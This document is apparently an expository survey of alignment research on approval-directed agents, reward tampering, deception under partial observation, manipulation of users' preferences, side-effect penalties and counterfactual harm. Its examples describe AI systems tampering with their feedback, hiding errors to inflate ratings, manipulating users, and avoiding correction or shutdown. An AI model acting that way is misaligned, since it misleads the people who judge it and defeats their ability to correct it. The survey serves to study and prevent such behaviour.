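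Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval*, turned the idea into a training method and tested it. Their agents collected apples in simulated rooms. The rooms also contained the feedback, stored as the distance between two blocks, so an agent could raise its score by pushing a block. The decoupled agent draws two actions independently from its current policy, performs one, and asks for a rating of the other. If pushing a block adds 10 to every rating, the action the agent asked about gets the extra 10 points. Because that action was drawn independently of the push, the extra points give no action an advantage over many rounds.

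| Agent | Episodes with tampering | Average task score |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 78% | 1.0 |
| Approval of the action performed | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval | 6% | 13.7 |
| Reference agent with secure feedback | 6% | 14.8 |

Most of the improvement came from approval alone. These agents tampered when they came across the blocks on their way to the apples, but didn't go looking for them. However, the experiment favored approval, because the ratings came from a network that had already learned the task from its true rewards. The mathematical guarantee covers only tampering that raises all ratings equally. It doesn't hold for what Uesato and colleagues call self-aggrandizing actions, which raise their own ratings in particular, as the email does if it makes Hugh fond of flattery. MONA, a later training method, also has an overseer rate each step by how well the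 overseer expects it to turn out.

### Approving the agent's thoughts

An agent may need goals to predict Hugh's ratings. It might run a calculation because the result will help it predict well, in which case part of the agent is pursuing an outcome. In *Possibility of act-based agents*, IssaRice reports a concern that these goal-directed parts could eventually overpower the approval-directed whole.

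Christiano proposes to apply the rule inside the agent as well. The agent would run the calculation because Hugh would rate running it highly. He thinks this might work better than maximising Hugh's approval. Hugh will sometimes give high ratings to actions he has misunderstood, and an agent that maximises his ratings may find and take those actions. But Hugh wouldn't approve of a search for his own mistakes, so an internally approval-directed agent wouldn't conduct one.

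The rule can't govern every step, because working out what Hugh would approve of takes computing steps of its own. At the lowest level, the program moves a number from one place to another because that is the next instruction. Christiano points out that the same is true of goal-directed programs. Programmers choose the low-level steps because they expect them to serve the program's purpose, and the machine carries them out without checking whether they do.

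It is harder to say how to build such an agent from a neural network. In the 2015 restatement on Arbital, Christiano describes two ways to score an agent's internal steps. The first scores each step by whether it leads to a highly rated final action, and the second gives each step its own rating. He prefers the second, but recognizes that standard training may in effect do the first, because it adjusts a network's internal connections according to how they affected the final score, without checking whether Hugh would have approved of the reasoning. Hugh could also misjudge reasoning just as he misjudges actions, so internal approval may reduce the problem without removing it. In 2014 Christiano called this probably the most important question for further work, and guessed that the answer would depend on how AI developed.

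Christiano has a partial reply to the worry that the agent might trick Hugh, which IssaRice also records, and it applies even if Hugh can't see the agent's reasoning. The agent searches over single actions, so a plan that deceives Hugh in five steps can succeed only if he would rate each step highly. How much this protects him depends on what counts as one action. Moving a cursor is too small to deceive anyone, but "handle the negotiations" could include many deceptive steps.

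### From imagined to actual ratings

By 2016 Christiano had a version that he said programmers could write right away. In Arbital's *Concrete approval-directed agents*, one learning system proposes actions, and 99% of the time the action goes ahead. In the remaining 1% of cases, a second system may challenge the proposal. If it does, a human operator scores both the proposal and the challenge, with help from further approval-directed agents. The challenged action doesn't take place, and the first system has to propose again. The operator therefore rates a description of the action, before there are any consequences to see.

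The scheme only works if the AI is nearly as good at explaining its actions as at choosing them. Christiano calls this "a tall order". A drone, for example, is much easier to train on how well it flies than on its reasons for each movement. The operator and her assistants must also be able to tell good explanations from bad ones, and the explanations must not manipulate her. A description written to win approval might distort her judgment as soon as she reads it. Christiano had earlier wanted a slightly weaker AI to filter what the operator saw. He dropped the filter after realising that the stronger systems might communicate with it, and he took this as a possible sign of more bad surprises to come.

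Approval then became one option within a larger programme called amplification, in which a person answers hard questions with help from copies of a model, and the answers are used to train a better model. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (Hubinger, 2020) compares two forms of amplification. In the imitative form, the model learns to give the answer the person would give with that help, while in the approval-based form, it learns to give the answer the person would rate highest with that help.

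Hubinger thought a model trained on approval might surpass one that imitates people, because people often recognise a good idea that they couldn't have produced. But the model also has a direct incentive to fool the person judging it, and he thought it would be difficult to guarantee good behaviour from a long chain of models each trained to win approval. He was also concerned that approval training would look much better than it is if bad ideas take years to fail, whereas its weakness would be obvious if they failed as soon as someone tried them.

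### A sceptic returns to the idea

Abram Demski made the case for approval more abstractly in *Stable Pointers to Value II* (2018). An agent that maximises the output of a scoring program may rewrite the program. Designers can prevent this by having the agent score its plans with the current program, which gives no special credit for rewriting it. An agent that maximises a person's evaluation may likewise manipulate the person. An approval-directed agent relies on the person's current judgment of its plans, and most people would reject a plan to brainwash them, however happy it would make them afterwards. Demski saw two difficulties: whether anyone could trust the agent's learned model of the person, and how the agent could compete with systems that plan ahead.

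In March 2026 Steven Byrnes, who has never believed that amplification would work well, tried to defend approval-direction without relying on amplification. Byrnes (2026), *“Act-based approval-directed agents”, for IDA skeptics*, argues that human pride already works like approval-direction. In his example, Alex admires Hugh, who prizes honesty. Alex would love Hugh's praise, and could get it by tricking Hugh into thinking that Alex is honest. But when Alex considers the trick, he first imagines what Hugh would think of it, and the plan repels him. Byrnes adds that other motives may still outweigh this one.

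The example makes it more plausible that a capable mind could work like this, but it doesn't resolve either of Demski's difficulties. An AI would need an imagined Hugh to judge far more plans than a real person could inspect, and the imagined Hugh might differ from the real one. The imagined Hugh also couldn't usefully judge plans in a science that the real Hugh has never heard of. One commenter suggested rewarding the AI for explanations that the imagined Hugh could follow and check by rerunning the experiments, which would help where experiments are quick.

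Another commenter asked what would correct the imagined approval if it drifted away from what is good. Byrnes had already told the same commenter that Alex's role model could affect his conduct even if the role model were long dead or a cartoon character. Such a role model can keep Alex honest but will never find out how his decisions turned out. Byrnes writes that he doesn't know whether there is a way to build a safe AI from the idea.

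## Influencing the judge and influencing the world

Someone who follows the example of a dead role model can't flatter or mislead him. Living judges can change their minds, so an AI system that depends on their ratings may get higher ratings by influencing them than by improving its work. Scoring by consequences avoids some of this problem, but somebody has to record the consequences, and the system may be able to influence the record.

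Suppose the assistant that recommended the new supplier is scored by the owner's rating that day. It can raise its score by making the owner more confident, whether or not the supplier is any good. If its score is instead the saving shown in the firm's accounts a year later, the owner's confidence no longer matters, but the assistant gains from anything that makes the accounts show a larger saving. If the owner gives the rating after a year, the assistant gains from a real saving, from accounts that overstate the saving, and from the owner coming to care less about money.

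### Causal influence diagrams

*Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) shows how to find possible incentives of this kind using a causal influence diagram. The diagram has a square for the system's decision, a diamond for the score it maximises, and circles for everything else that matters. The arrows, which never form a loop, show which things can directly affect others, except that arrows into the square show what the system knows when it decides.

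In one of the paper's examples, a recommender system chooses posts and is scored by the number of clicks. The posts affect clicks directly, because people click on what interests them, and indirectly, by changing the user's opinions. The designers want the system to use only the direct effect, but the indirect one could give it an incentive to make users more emotional, if emotional users click more predictably.

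A system has a control incentive over something if it could score better by changing that thing. To test for one exactly, start with the decision that gives the highest expected score. Then change one thing, X, to what it would have been under some other decision *d*, and leave the decision's other effects alone. The system has a control incentive over X if the expected score changes:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[U_{X_d} \mid \text{pa}] \neq \mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[U \mid \text{pa}]$$

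Here $\pi^*$ is the best policy (a rule for choosing), pa is the information available to the system, $U$ is the score, and $U_{X_d}$ is the score when only X responds to *d*. If several policies are equally good, the inequality must hold for all of them.

Suppose the owner's rating is ten times the probability they assign to the supplier succeeding. After a full report, the owner thinks this probability is 90% and gives a 9. After a report that leaves out the risk, the owner thinks it is 99% and gives a 9.9, so leaving out the risk is the best policy. If we change only the owner's belief back to 90%, the rating falls to 9, so the assistant has a control incentive over the belief. If we change only the money the firm later saves, the rating stays at 9.9 because the owner has already given it.

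Everitt and colleagues proved that a diagram allows a control incentive over X exactly when a path of arrows runs from the decision through X to the score. An arrow shows only that one thing *can* affect another, so *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) uses diagrams only to rule incentives out. The diagrams also can't show which of two incentives is stronger, and whoever draws them has to know the real causal relationships.

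A system may still affect things that it has no incentive to control. According to *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024), an agent can bring about an outcome intentionally only if a path runs from its decision through that outcome to its score. Without such a path, any effect on the outcome is a side effect, though it may be harmful.

### Four ways to score the same recommendation

If the owner rates the recommendation immediately, an arrow runs from the recommendation to the owner's belief about it, and another from that belief to the rating. The recommendation also affects the firm's finances, but no arrow leads from the finances to the rating. The assistant may therefore have a control incentive over the owner's belief, but it has none over what happens to the firm. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) proves a similar result for systems that take many steps.

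If the owner waits a year before rating the recommendation, it can affect the rating through the finances and what the owner hears about them. But the assistant may also have changed the owner's preferences in the meantime, which would affect the rating too. Waiting therefore gives the assistant an incentive to improve the actual finances, but the assistant still has an incentive to influence the owner.

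A developer could instead train a model of the owner's judgments in advance and score each recommendation by the rating it predicts. Each recommendation gets its score before the owner sees it, so the assistant can't raise that score by influencing the owner. Everitt and colleagues suggest this design for the recommender, which would maximise the clicks predicted by a separate model of the user's preferences. They warn that the model must predict what the original user would click, unaffected by earlier posts. The assistant still has a control incentive over the prediction, and it gains from any recommendation that the model overrates.

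The last option is to score the assistant by the saving shown in the accounts. The assistant's recommendation can change that figure by changing the firm's finances, but if the assistant can influence the bookkeeping, it can also change the figure directly. The paper on reward tampering distinguishes influence on the information that goes into a score from influence on the program that calculates it. An assistant that keeps the firm's books could influence the information without touching the program.

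| How the assistant gets its score | It may gain by influencing | It gains nothing by influencing |
|---|---|---|
| The owner's rating now | The owner's present beliefs | The real result |
| The owner's rating after a year | The real result, what the owner hears about it, the owner's later preferences | Nothing in this table is excluded |
| The predicted rating of an owner who hasn't seen the output | The prediction, including its errors | The owner's beliefs and preferences, the real result |
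| The saving in the accounts | The real result, the accounts | The owner's opinions, unless they affect the result or the accounts |

The table covers only one recommendation. If the assistant optimizes for good ratings all year, this month's result may affect next month's rating, which gives the assistant another way to influence its ratings. Every design also has to store the score somewhere, and a system that can access the stored score may have an incentive to change it.

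The firm can remove some of these paths by dividing up the work. If an outside accountant prepares the accounts from bank records, and the assistant can't influence the accountant or change the records, it can improve the accounts only by improving the firm's finances. The owner's beliefs are harder to protect this way because the assistant's job is to inform the owner.

### Judges who see only part of what happened

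An incentive to influence beliefs is most worrying when the judge can't check them. In *When Your AIs Deceive You*, Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) worked out what RLHF does when people see only part of a system's behaviour. In their model, a judge compares two attempts at a task, forms a belief about what happened in each, and tends to prefer the one that seems more valuable. Standard RLHF treats these choices as if the judge had seen everything, so it trains the system to make its work look good.

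Let $J$ be the average true value of a system's work, and $J_{\text{obs}}$ the average value it appears to have. They differ by the judge's mistakes:

$$J_{\text{obs}} = J + \bar{E}^{+} - \bar{E}^{-}$$

Here $\bar{E}^{+}$ is the average overestimate and $\bar{E}^{-}$ the average underestimate. If the policy that looks best is not actually the best, it has a lower $J$ and a higher $J_{\text{obs}}$ than the best policy, so it must have a larger average overestimate, a smaller average underestimate, or both. Lang and colleagues call the first failure deceptive inflation and the second overjustification. They prove that at least one must occur in this case, provided that the same events always look the same to the judge.

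For example, an assistant installs software for a user who sees only a log. If it works normally, the log is short and the work is worth 6, but the user suspects that it skipped a step and values the work at 5. If it hides error messages, the work is worth only 3 but looks worth 7, which is deceptive inflation. If it records every step at length, the user loses time reading, so the work is worth 5.5, and the user values it correctly. This is overjustification, which the user rates above the normal method even though it is worth less. Lang and colleagues compare it to a doctoral student who spends a whole weekly meeting proving that they did last week's work, leaving no time to discuss what to do next.

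Telling judges to be more suspicious may not help. In simulations of two such installation tasks, the system learned to hide errors when the simulated user was too trusting of logs that showed no errors, and to write long logs when the user was too suspicious of silent ones.

Designers could try to correct for what the judge can't see. Lang and colleagues prove that this sometimes works, but some ambiguity may remain even with unlimited ratings and perfect knowledge of the judge's beliefs. If a successful installation looks the same whether or not the assistant was suppressing errors, designers can learn only the average value of the two cases from the ratings. A learning algorithm could then put a very high value on success with the errors suppressed and still match every rating. In four small tests, training that allowed for the judge's limited view found the best policy three times, though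 one of those was by luck, and ordinary training never found it.

The theory generously assumes that judges choose rationally apart from random noise. It also leaves out cases in which the AI itself tells judges how its work turned out, as many assistants do. People's beliefs about the AI can also affect their preferences. In *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (2025), researchers changed the preferences people gave by changing what they believed the agent could do.

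A judge who sees everything may still predict the consequences badly. Liang and colleagues treat this as a separate problem, because in Lang and colleagues' model the value of the work doesn't depend on what happens after the interaction ends. An owner who saw the assistant's full forecast would learn about the missing 10% but still wouldn't know whether the supplier will fail.

Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) study when a second reader could remove the incentive to deceive. In *Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games*, they add a monitor that reads the full record and reports any deception, and a verifier that checks the report and penalises the agent if the report is right. They prove that if the verifier is perfect and the expected penalty for deceiving always exceeds the gain, the agent won't deceive in any equilibrium, where neither the agent nor the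 monitor can do better by changing its own behaviour.

The result can still hold with an imperfect verifier. A correct report always earns at least *c* more than an incorrect one, so it still earns more if each of the verifier's scores is off by less than *c*/2 on average. The penalties must also remain large enough. But the theorems assume that the record contains evidence of any deception and that some honest policy is among the best available. They don't cover harm that nobody could detect from the record.

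### Rating an action that the system didn't take

In decoupled approval, which Uesato and colleagues tested on the apple-collecting agents, the judge rates an action drawn independently of the one the agent performs. This makes some kinds of tampering useless even if nobody detects them.

Suppose collecting apples deserves a rating of 0.8 and pushing a block deserves 0.2. Pushing the block also adds 10 to whatever rating the agent receives that turn. The agent currently chooses each action half the time.

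| Method | Average rating for collecting | Average rating for pushing |
|---|---|---|
| Rate the action performed | 0.8 | 10.2 |
| Decoupled approval | 5.8 | 5.2 |
| Decoupled approval, if pushing raises only its own ratings | 0.8 | 5.2 |

With decoupling, both actions gain 5 on average, because the agent pushes the block on half its turns whichever action the judge is rating. Collecting keeps its true lead of 0.6. Uesato and colleagues prove that the average training update is then the same as with honest ratings. The last row shows a self-aggrandizing action, which the proof doesn't cover.

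The alternative, penalising tampering, did badly in the same experiment. Uesato and colleagues trained a network to recognise tampering and penalised agents when the network flagged it. These agents tampered in 84% of episodes, about as often as those trained by ordinary reinforcement learning.

The proof also assumes accurate ratings, which are harder to give here because the judge has to imagine the results of an action that wasn't taken. For the same reason, decoupled approval can't use real hindsight. If the firm switches suppliers while the owner rates the advice to stay, the year's accounts show only the result of switching. The method protects the owner's forecast from some kinds of tampering but doesn't make it better informed.

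### Leaving the judge's opinions out of the score

Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, propose a more general repair. The designers first identify the "delicate" parts of the world, which are easy to manipulate and hard to set a good target for, such as users' political opinions. Training then takes three steps:

1. The designers choose a default way for the system to act, and estimate how the delicate part would develop if it acted that way.
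2. They score each possible action as if the delicate part had developed like that, while counting the action's other effects normally.
3. They train the system to maximise this score.

The score no longer depends on how the system changes the delicate part, so the system has no incentive to control it. If the designers can't simulate the default behaviour, they can use a simple rule for how opinions usually change, or assume that opinions stay where they started. Farquhar and colleagues show that decoupled approval is a special case, in which the default action is another action sampled from the agent's own policy.

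In one example, an agent must reach an ice cream before it melts. The long route earns 1 point and the short route earns 10, but a person is blocking the short route. An ordinary agent pushes the person into a river and earns 10 points. The path-specific agent calculates its score as if the person were still blocking the short route, which makes that route worthless, so it takes the long one. If the person falls in for some other reason, the path-specific agent takes the short route.

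This repair works only if the delicate part is also stable, meaning that the system is unlikely to damage it by accident. Farquhar and colleagues tested this in a simulated recommender whose users gradually came to prefer whatever it showed them. Path-specific training slowed this change without much loss of accuracy, but didn't stop it. Even random recommendations changed preferences somewhat. The designers also need to know what would have happened under the default. For effects over several steps, they can't learn this from experiments alone and need a simulator or further assumptions about causes.

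The method is harder to apply to advice. If the score ignores every change in the owner's beliefs, the assistant has no incentive to mislead the owner, but also none to tell the owner about the 10%. The designers would have to distinguish informing from manipulating before drawing the diagram.

Scoring plans by the judge's current standards, the remedy Demski described, may lead the system to resist legitimate changes to those standards. In an example from Everitt and colleagues' work on reward tampering, a reward program wrongly gives an agent more reward for rocks than for diamonds, and the agent can visit a user who would correct the program. An agent that expects the correction to change its later actions avoids the user and keeps collecting rocks. An agent that ignores this effect when planning neither seeks nor avoids the correction. A third agent scores its plans by the reward program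 that would have resulted if it had followed a safe policy, such as going straight to the user. It collects diamonds, but only because its designers chose a suitable safe policy and it can predict what the user would have done.

### Preferences that the system can change

These repairs are meant to protect the judge's opinions from the system. In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) ask what a system should maximise if it can change those opinions and some changes might be good. In their main example, an AI can show Bob conspiracy theories. Bob initially rates this at −100, but the theories turn him into a conspiracy theorist who rates it at 100.

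Suppose the AI shows Bob conspiracy theories three times. By his original preferences, the total is −300. If Bob rates each occasion at the time, he gives −100, then 100 and 100, for a total of 100. If he rates all three afterwards, the total is 300. Rating in hindsight therefore gives the AI the strongest reason to change him, because his original objection no longer counts. Carroll and colleagues call this "carte blanche for influence incentives". Showing Bob more evidence wouldn't fix this, because he isn't mistaken about what happened.

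They compare eight possible objectives and find a problem with each.

| Whose preferences count | Main problem |
|---|---|
| The person's at each moment | The system gains by making the person easier to satisfy |
| The person's at the end | Earlier objections don't count |
| The person's at the start | The system may hold the person to preferences they would have outgrown |
| Those the person would have had without the system | The system gets no credit for helping the person improve on them |
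| The person's at each moment, if the system leaves their development unchanged | The system may be able to do very little |
| The person's at each moment, looking only one step ahead | The system is less capable, and some manipulation pays off immediately |
| One set that the designers consider correct | The designers have to justify their choice |
| Every set the person could have, each of which must rate the system at least as well as its absence | Often only doing nothing qualifies |

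Using the person's original preferences doesn't guarantee that the system will leave those preferences unchanged. In an example adapted from Parfit, Derek wants above all to be a poet, but would hate the life once he had it. An assistant that serves his original ambition will encourage him to become a poet and keep him at it, although this changes his preferences and makes him miserable.

Changing the horizon doesn't solve the problem either. Carroll and colleagues consider a simple case in which the AI can permanently change a person from one set of preferences to another. An AI that maximises ratings over a long enough period will make the change if the average rating it can get afterwards is higher than the best it can get otherwise. In Bob's case, the initial −100 matters less as the 100s accumulate. Clickbait is the opposite case, because it wins a click now but loses the user's trust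 later. A recommender that looks only one step ahead will choose it, while one that looks further ahead may not.

Carroll and colleagues conclude that designers must either accept a very cautious system or decide which kinds of influence are acceptable. Designers can't make that decision from the ratings alone, because Bob's ratings could equally describe a child who hates practising the violin until she can play it well, and many people would think her teacher was right to persist.

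## What an output's consequences are compared with

A judge who says that an output turned out badly needs to state the baseline, which is the alternative course of events with which the judge compares the output's consequences. The violin teacher can defend her persistence by saying that the child is better off than if the teacher had given up. A parent might reply that the child would have taken up painting and been happier. They agree about what happened but disagree about the baseline.

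### One decision and five baselines

A firm hands its purchasing to an AI assistant in January, and the assistant soon replaces the firm's supplier with another, called North. In June it replaces North with a third supplier, South. The firm's monthly earnings fall from $10,000 in May to $8,000 in December, by which time prices have risen across the trade. Was the switch to South a good decision?

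| Baseline | What it means here | Monthly profit | Verdict on the switch |
|---|---|---|---|
| The state before | The firm in May | $10,000 | $2,000 worse |
| The AI never acts | The firm keeps its old supplier, because the owner thinks the assistant is handling purchasing | $4,000 | $4,000 better |
| The AI does nothing from this step on | The firm stays with North | $9,000 | $1,000 worse |
| The principal acts alone | The owner has no assistant and finds another supplier in the autumn | $7,000 | $1,000 better |
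| The best available option | The assistant picks East in June | $11,000 | $3,000 worse |

Comparing the outcome with May counts a price rise that hit every firm against the assistant. Comparing it with never acting counts what the assistant gained in January by leaving the old supplier as a benefit of the June switch. Comparing it with staying with North isolates the effect of the June decision, which cost the firm $1,000 a month. But an owner deciding whether to keep the assistant should compare the outcome with what the firm would earn without one, and on that comparison the assistant is worth up to $1,000 a month. If the baseline is the best available option, even a perfect decision scores zero, because no decision can do better than that option.

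Only the May figure comes from the firm's accounts. The others are estimates of things that never happened.

The baseline often doesn't change which option is best. South earns $1,000 less than North whatever fixed amount we subtract from both. The baseline matters when the judge gives a yes-or-no verdict, when losses count for more than equal gains, or when the system can affect the baseline. The cautious system in the miners case scored 0 out of 100 because it was judged by a yes-or-no comparison with the best available option.

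### Side effects and doing nothing

AI researchers had to choose a baseline when they tried to stop systems from doing incidental damage. Designers can't list everything a robot shouldn't break, so Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, subtract a general penalty for changing the world:

$$\text{total reward} = r(s_t, a_t) - \beta\, d(s_{t+1}; s'_{t+1})$$

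Here $r$ is the reward for taking action $a_t$ in state $s_t$, $s_{t+1}$ is the state that results, $s'_{t+1}$ is the baseline state, $d$ measures how far the result departs from the baseline, and $\beta$ sets how heavily that departure counts. With a suitable $\beta$, a robot crossing a room will walk round a vase, because breaking it saves only a little time, but a robot making an omelette will still break the eggs, because it can't earn the reward otherwise.

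If the baseline is the starting state, the agent has a reason to stop other people from changing anything. Krakovna and colleagues tested this in a simulated restaurant where a conveyor belt carries sushi to a hungry customer. The agent could reach its goal just as quickly without touching the sushi, but agents with two of the three penalties they tried took it off the belt because eating it is irreversible.

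Using a world in which the agent never acted as the baseline solves this problem, since the customer would have eaten the sushi anyway. However, this baseline can reward the agent for undoing its own good work. In another test, a vase on a moving belt will break when it reaches the end, and the agent earns 50 points for taking it off. The vase breaks in the baseline world, so it counts as a departure from the baseline for as long as it stays intact.

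Suppose this departure costs 2 points a step and 18 steps remain. An agent that rescues the vase and leaves it alone ends with 50 − 36 = 14 points. If it puts the vase back and lets it break after three steps, it ends with 50 − 6 = 44. Several of the agents that Krakovna and colleagues trained with this baseline put the vase back. Agents trained with no penalty almost always left it safe, so the penalty was causing the damage it was meant to prevent.

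*Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) introduced the stepwise inaction baseline to remove this incentive. At each step, it compares what the agent did with what would have happened if the agent had done nothing at that step, leaving its earlier actions in place. The agent loses 2 points once for rescuing the vase and keeps 48. Putting the vase back would lose the agent more points, because the baseline is now a world where the vase is safe.

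Stepwise comparison can miss delayed effects. If an agent puts a vase on the belt, the vase is still intact a moment later, and by the time it breaks, the baseline already includes the breakage. Krakovna and colleagues therefore project both worlds forward, with the agent doing nothing further in either, and compare the two futures. Someone judging the June switch would likewise have to project the firm's profits with South and with North, since the profits might be identical on the day of the switch.

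The other choice is how to measure the departure. A crude measure asks only how easily the agent could get back to the baseline, so it gives the same maximum penalty for breaking one vase or a hundred. Relative reachability asks instead how many possible states the agent has made harder to reach:

$$d_{RR}(s_t; s'_t) = \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{s \in S} \max\big(R(s'_t; s) - R(s_t; s),\, 0\big)$$

$S$ is the set of all states, and $R(x; s)$ is how easily the agent can get from $x$ to $s$, on a scale from 0 (impossible) to 1. If an action makes 20 of 100 states unreachable, and $R$ from the baseline to each of those 20 was 1, the penalty is 0.2.

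Turner and colleagues look at goals instead of states. Their method, attainable utility preservation, gives the agent some extra goals and penalises any change in how well it could pursue them:

$$R_{AUP}(s,a) = R(s,a) - \lambda\, \frac{\sum_i |Q_i(s,a) - Q_i(s,\varnothing)|}{\sum_i Q_i(s,\varnothing)}$$

$Q_i(s,a)$ is the most the agent could expect to earn on extra goal $i$ after taking action $a$, $\varnothing$ means doing nothing, and $\lambda$ is the weight of the penalty. Suppose the agent could earn 10 points on each of two extra goals if it does nothing, but after breaking a machine it could earn 10 on the first and only 4 on the second. The penalty is 6/20 = 0.3. With $\lambda$ at 0.67, the setting in most of the tests, the agent loses about 0.2 points.

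The extra goals don't have to include what the designers really want. Five random goals were enough in one test, presumably because a broken machine makes many goals harder to achieve.

Turner and colleagues penalise gains in ability as well as losses. If the designers are about to switch a robot off, hiding from them leaves it better able to pursue its goals than doing nothing would, so a penalty for losses alone wouldn't discourage hiding. But Krakovna and colleagues point out that penalising all change also makes it harder for an agent to make improvements. A purchasing assistant might be penalised for doubling the firm's budget.

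The weight $\lambda$ matters too, because in these tests an agent with $\lambda$ above 1 never finished its task. The method in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) adjusts $\lambda$ while the system runs, which gives guarantees on the long-run rate of undesirable outcomes.

Doing nothing isn't always harmless. Krakovna and colleagues give the example of a car on a winding road, which will crash if the driver does nothing. Compared with a crash, spilling coffee over the seats doesn't count as damage. Following the road would be a better baseline, but designers would then need to know what normal behaviour is for each task.

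### Two drugs with the same survival rate

A baseline also helps decide whether an action harmed someone or only failed to save them. In *Counterfactual harm*, Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022) imagine a disease that kills half of untreated patients. Drug 1 cures 60% and does nothing for the rest, half of whom recover anyway, so 80% survive. Drug 2 cures 80% and kills the other 20% through an allergic reaction.

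| Per 1,000 patients | Survive | Would have died untreated, but live | Would have lived untreated, but die |
|---|---|---|---|
| No treatment | 500 | 0 | 0 |
| Drug 1 | 800 | 300 | 0 |
| Drug 2 | 800 | 400 | 100 |

A judge who counts survivors can't tell the drugs apart. But drug 2 kills 200 patients, and half of them would have recovered without it. Richens and colleagues observe that doctors systematically prefer drug 1 in such cases. They define the expected harm of an action $a$ as the average amount by which people do worse than they would have done under a default action $\bar a$:

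$$h(a) = \mathbb{E}\big[\max(0,\ U_{\bar a} - U_a)\big]$$

$U_a$ is how well a person fares after the action, and $U_{\bar a}$ is how well the same person would have fared under the default. The benefit $b(a)$ is defined the same way as the harm, but with the subtraction reversed. If survival counts as 1 and death as 0, and the default is no treatment, drug 1 has a harm of 0 and drug 2 a harm of 0.1. Benefit minus harm always equals the average improvement over the default, which is 0.3 for both drugs. Someone who only maximises average results will therefore accept any amount of extra harm in return for an equal extra benefit.

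The figure of 100 deaths assumes that the allergy is equally common among patients who would have recovered and those who wouldn't. Drug 2 would harm nobody if the allergy struck only patients who were going to die anyway, and 200 people if it struck only patients who were going to recover. Survival rates would be the same in all these cases and with drug 1, so a trial that recorded only who lived couldn't measure the harm. We know that drug 1 is harmless because we know how it works.

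Richens and colleagues suggest maximising $U - \lambda h$, where $\lambda$ (unrelated to Turner's) is the extra weight given to harm. Any positive weight favours drug 1 here. But suppose drug 2 cured 85% and killed 15%. With $\lambda = 1$, drug 1 would score 0.8 and drug 2 would score 0.85 − 0.075 = 0.775, so drug 1 would still be chosen, even though 50 more patients in every 1,000 would die than with drug 2. A patient who only wanted to live, and didn't know whether they were allergic, would choose drug 2. That seems to me a serious drawback of weighting harm heavily, although a doctor may have reasons to avoid killing that a patient doesn't share.

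The idea is more persuasive when a system would otherwise take responsibility for everything that happens. In another example, Alice has a risky investment, and her AI assistant can multiply it by up to 20, add a guaranteed $10 to the return, or cancel it. An assistant that penalises variable returns never adds the free $10. It changes the size of the investment or cancels it, depending on how cautious it is, because it can't distinguish losses it causes from losses the market would have caused anyway. An assistant that penalises harm relative to leaving the investment alone never cancels, but it still multiplies the investment by 20 unless it counts harm about thirteen times as heavily as benefit.

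Richens and colleagues prove that having people mark down deaths that a drug caused can't teach a system the distinction in every environment. For any score that depends only on the circumstances, the action and the outcome, some change in how actions lead to outcomes can make the best-scoring action needlessly harmful, even if the system retrains. An action is needlessly harmful if another would do at least as well on average with less harm. The theorem needs only mild assumptions about what people want, but it doesn't show how often such changes happen.

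### Pre-emption and omission

Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, use a default level of wellbeing instead of a default action. On their definition, an action harms someone if two conditions hold:

$$u(o) < d \quad \text{and} \quad u(o) < u(o')$$

The first condition is that the actual outcome $o$ leaves the person below the default level $d$. The second is that taking the action instead of some alternative caused $o$ rather than a better outcome $o'$. To test for causation, Beckers and colleagues change the action and may keep some other facts as they were.

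Simply comparing an outcome with what would otherwise have happened can miss harm in cases of pre-emption, where one cause acts before another that would have had the same result. In an example from Beckers and colleagues, a military drone bombs a refugee camp by mistake, just before rebels would have killed everyone in it. The refugees would have died even if the drone had done nothing, so the simple comparison shows no harm. Beckers and colleagues instead hold fixed the fact that the rebels didn't kill anyone. Given that fact, the refugees would have lived without the bomb, so the drone harmed them. Richens and colleagues reach similar verdicts by counting only the action's direct effect and leaving out its effect on what others do.

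Omissions raise a different problem. In one example, Batman considers giving Robin a set of golf clubs but keeps them. Robin is worse off than he would be with the clubs, but it would be odd to say Batman harmed him. Beckers and colleagues set the default at having no clubs, unless Robin has good reason to expect them. They treat tipping the same way, so a customer who leaves no tip harms a waiter in the United States but not in a country where waiters don't expect one. Richens and colleagues use a default action instead, which is to keep the clubs.

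Each group has a counterexample to the other's approach. Beckers and colleagues describe a doctor whose patient has a rare and terrible reaction to the usual medicine. If prescribing that medicine is the default action, the doctor counts as having done no harm. Richens and colleagues reply that the judge should compare the medicine with no treatment, and that an action can't be harmful compared with itself.

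Richens and colleagues object to Beckers and colleagues' definition with the case of an officer who could swim out to a drowning soldier. One sniper will kill the soldier if the officer tries, and another will kill him if the officer doesn't. The officer stays on the bank and the soldier dies. If we hold fixed that the first sniper didn't fire, a rescue would have worked, so under that definition, the officer is to blame for a death he couldn't prevent. This is a good objection to letting a judge hold any fact fixed, but Richens and colleagues also leave the judge to decide which effects to count.

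How harmful each of the two drugs is judged to be depends on the default it is compared with. Richens and colleagues report that the companion paper, *Quantifying Harm* (2022), finds drug 1 harmful because some patients who died on it would have lived on drug 2. If the allergy is independent of everything else, 160 of the 200 patients who die on each drug would have survived on the other. A judge who compares each death with the best available treatment will therefore find the drugs equally harmful.

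Beckers and colleagues apply their definition of harm to a hospital whose AI reads brain scans more accurately than people do. The AI misses an operable tumour that a human would probably have found, and the patient dies. The family compares this death with what a human reader would have achieved. The hospital says using the AI is the best policy, and would compare the death only with results that could have occurred under that policy. The definition doesn't settle the dispute, but it shows that the two sides can agree on every fact about the scan and still disagree about whether the patient was harmed.

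### Robotaxis and human drivers

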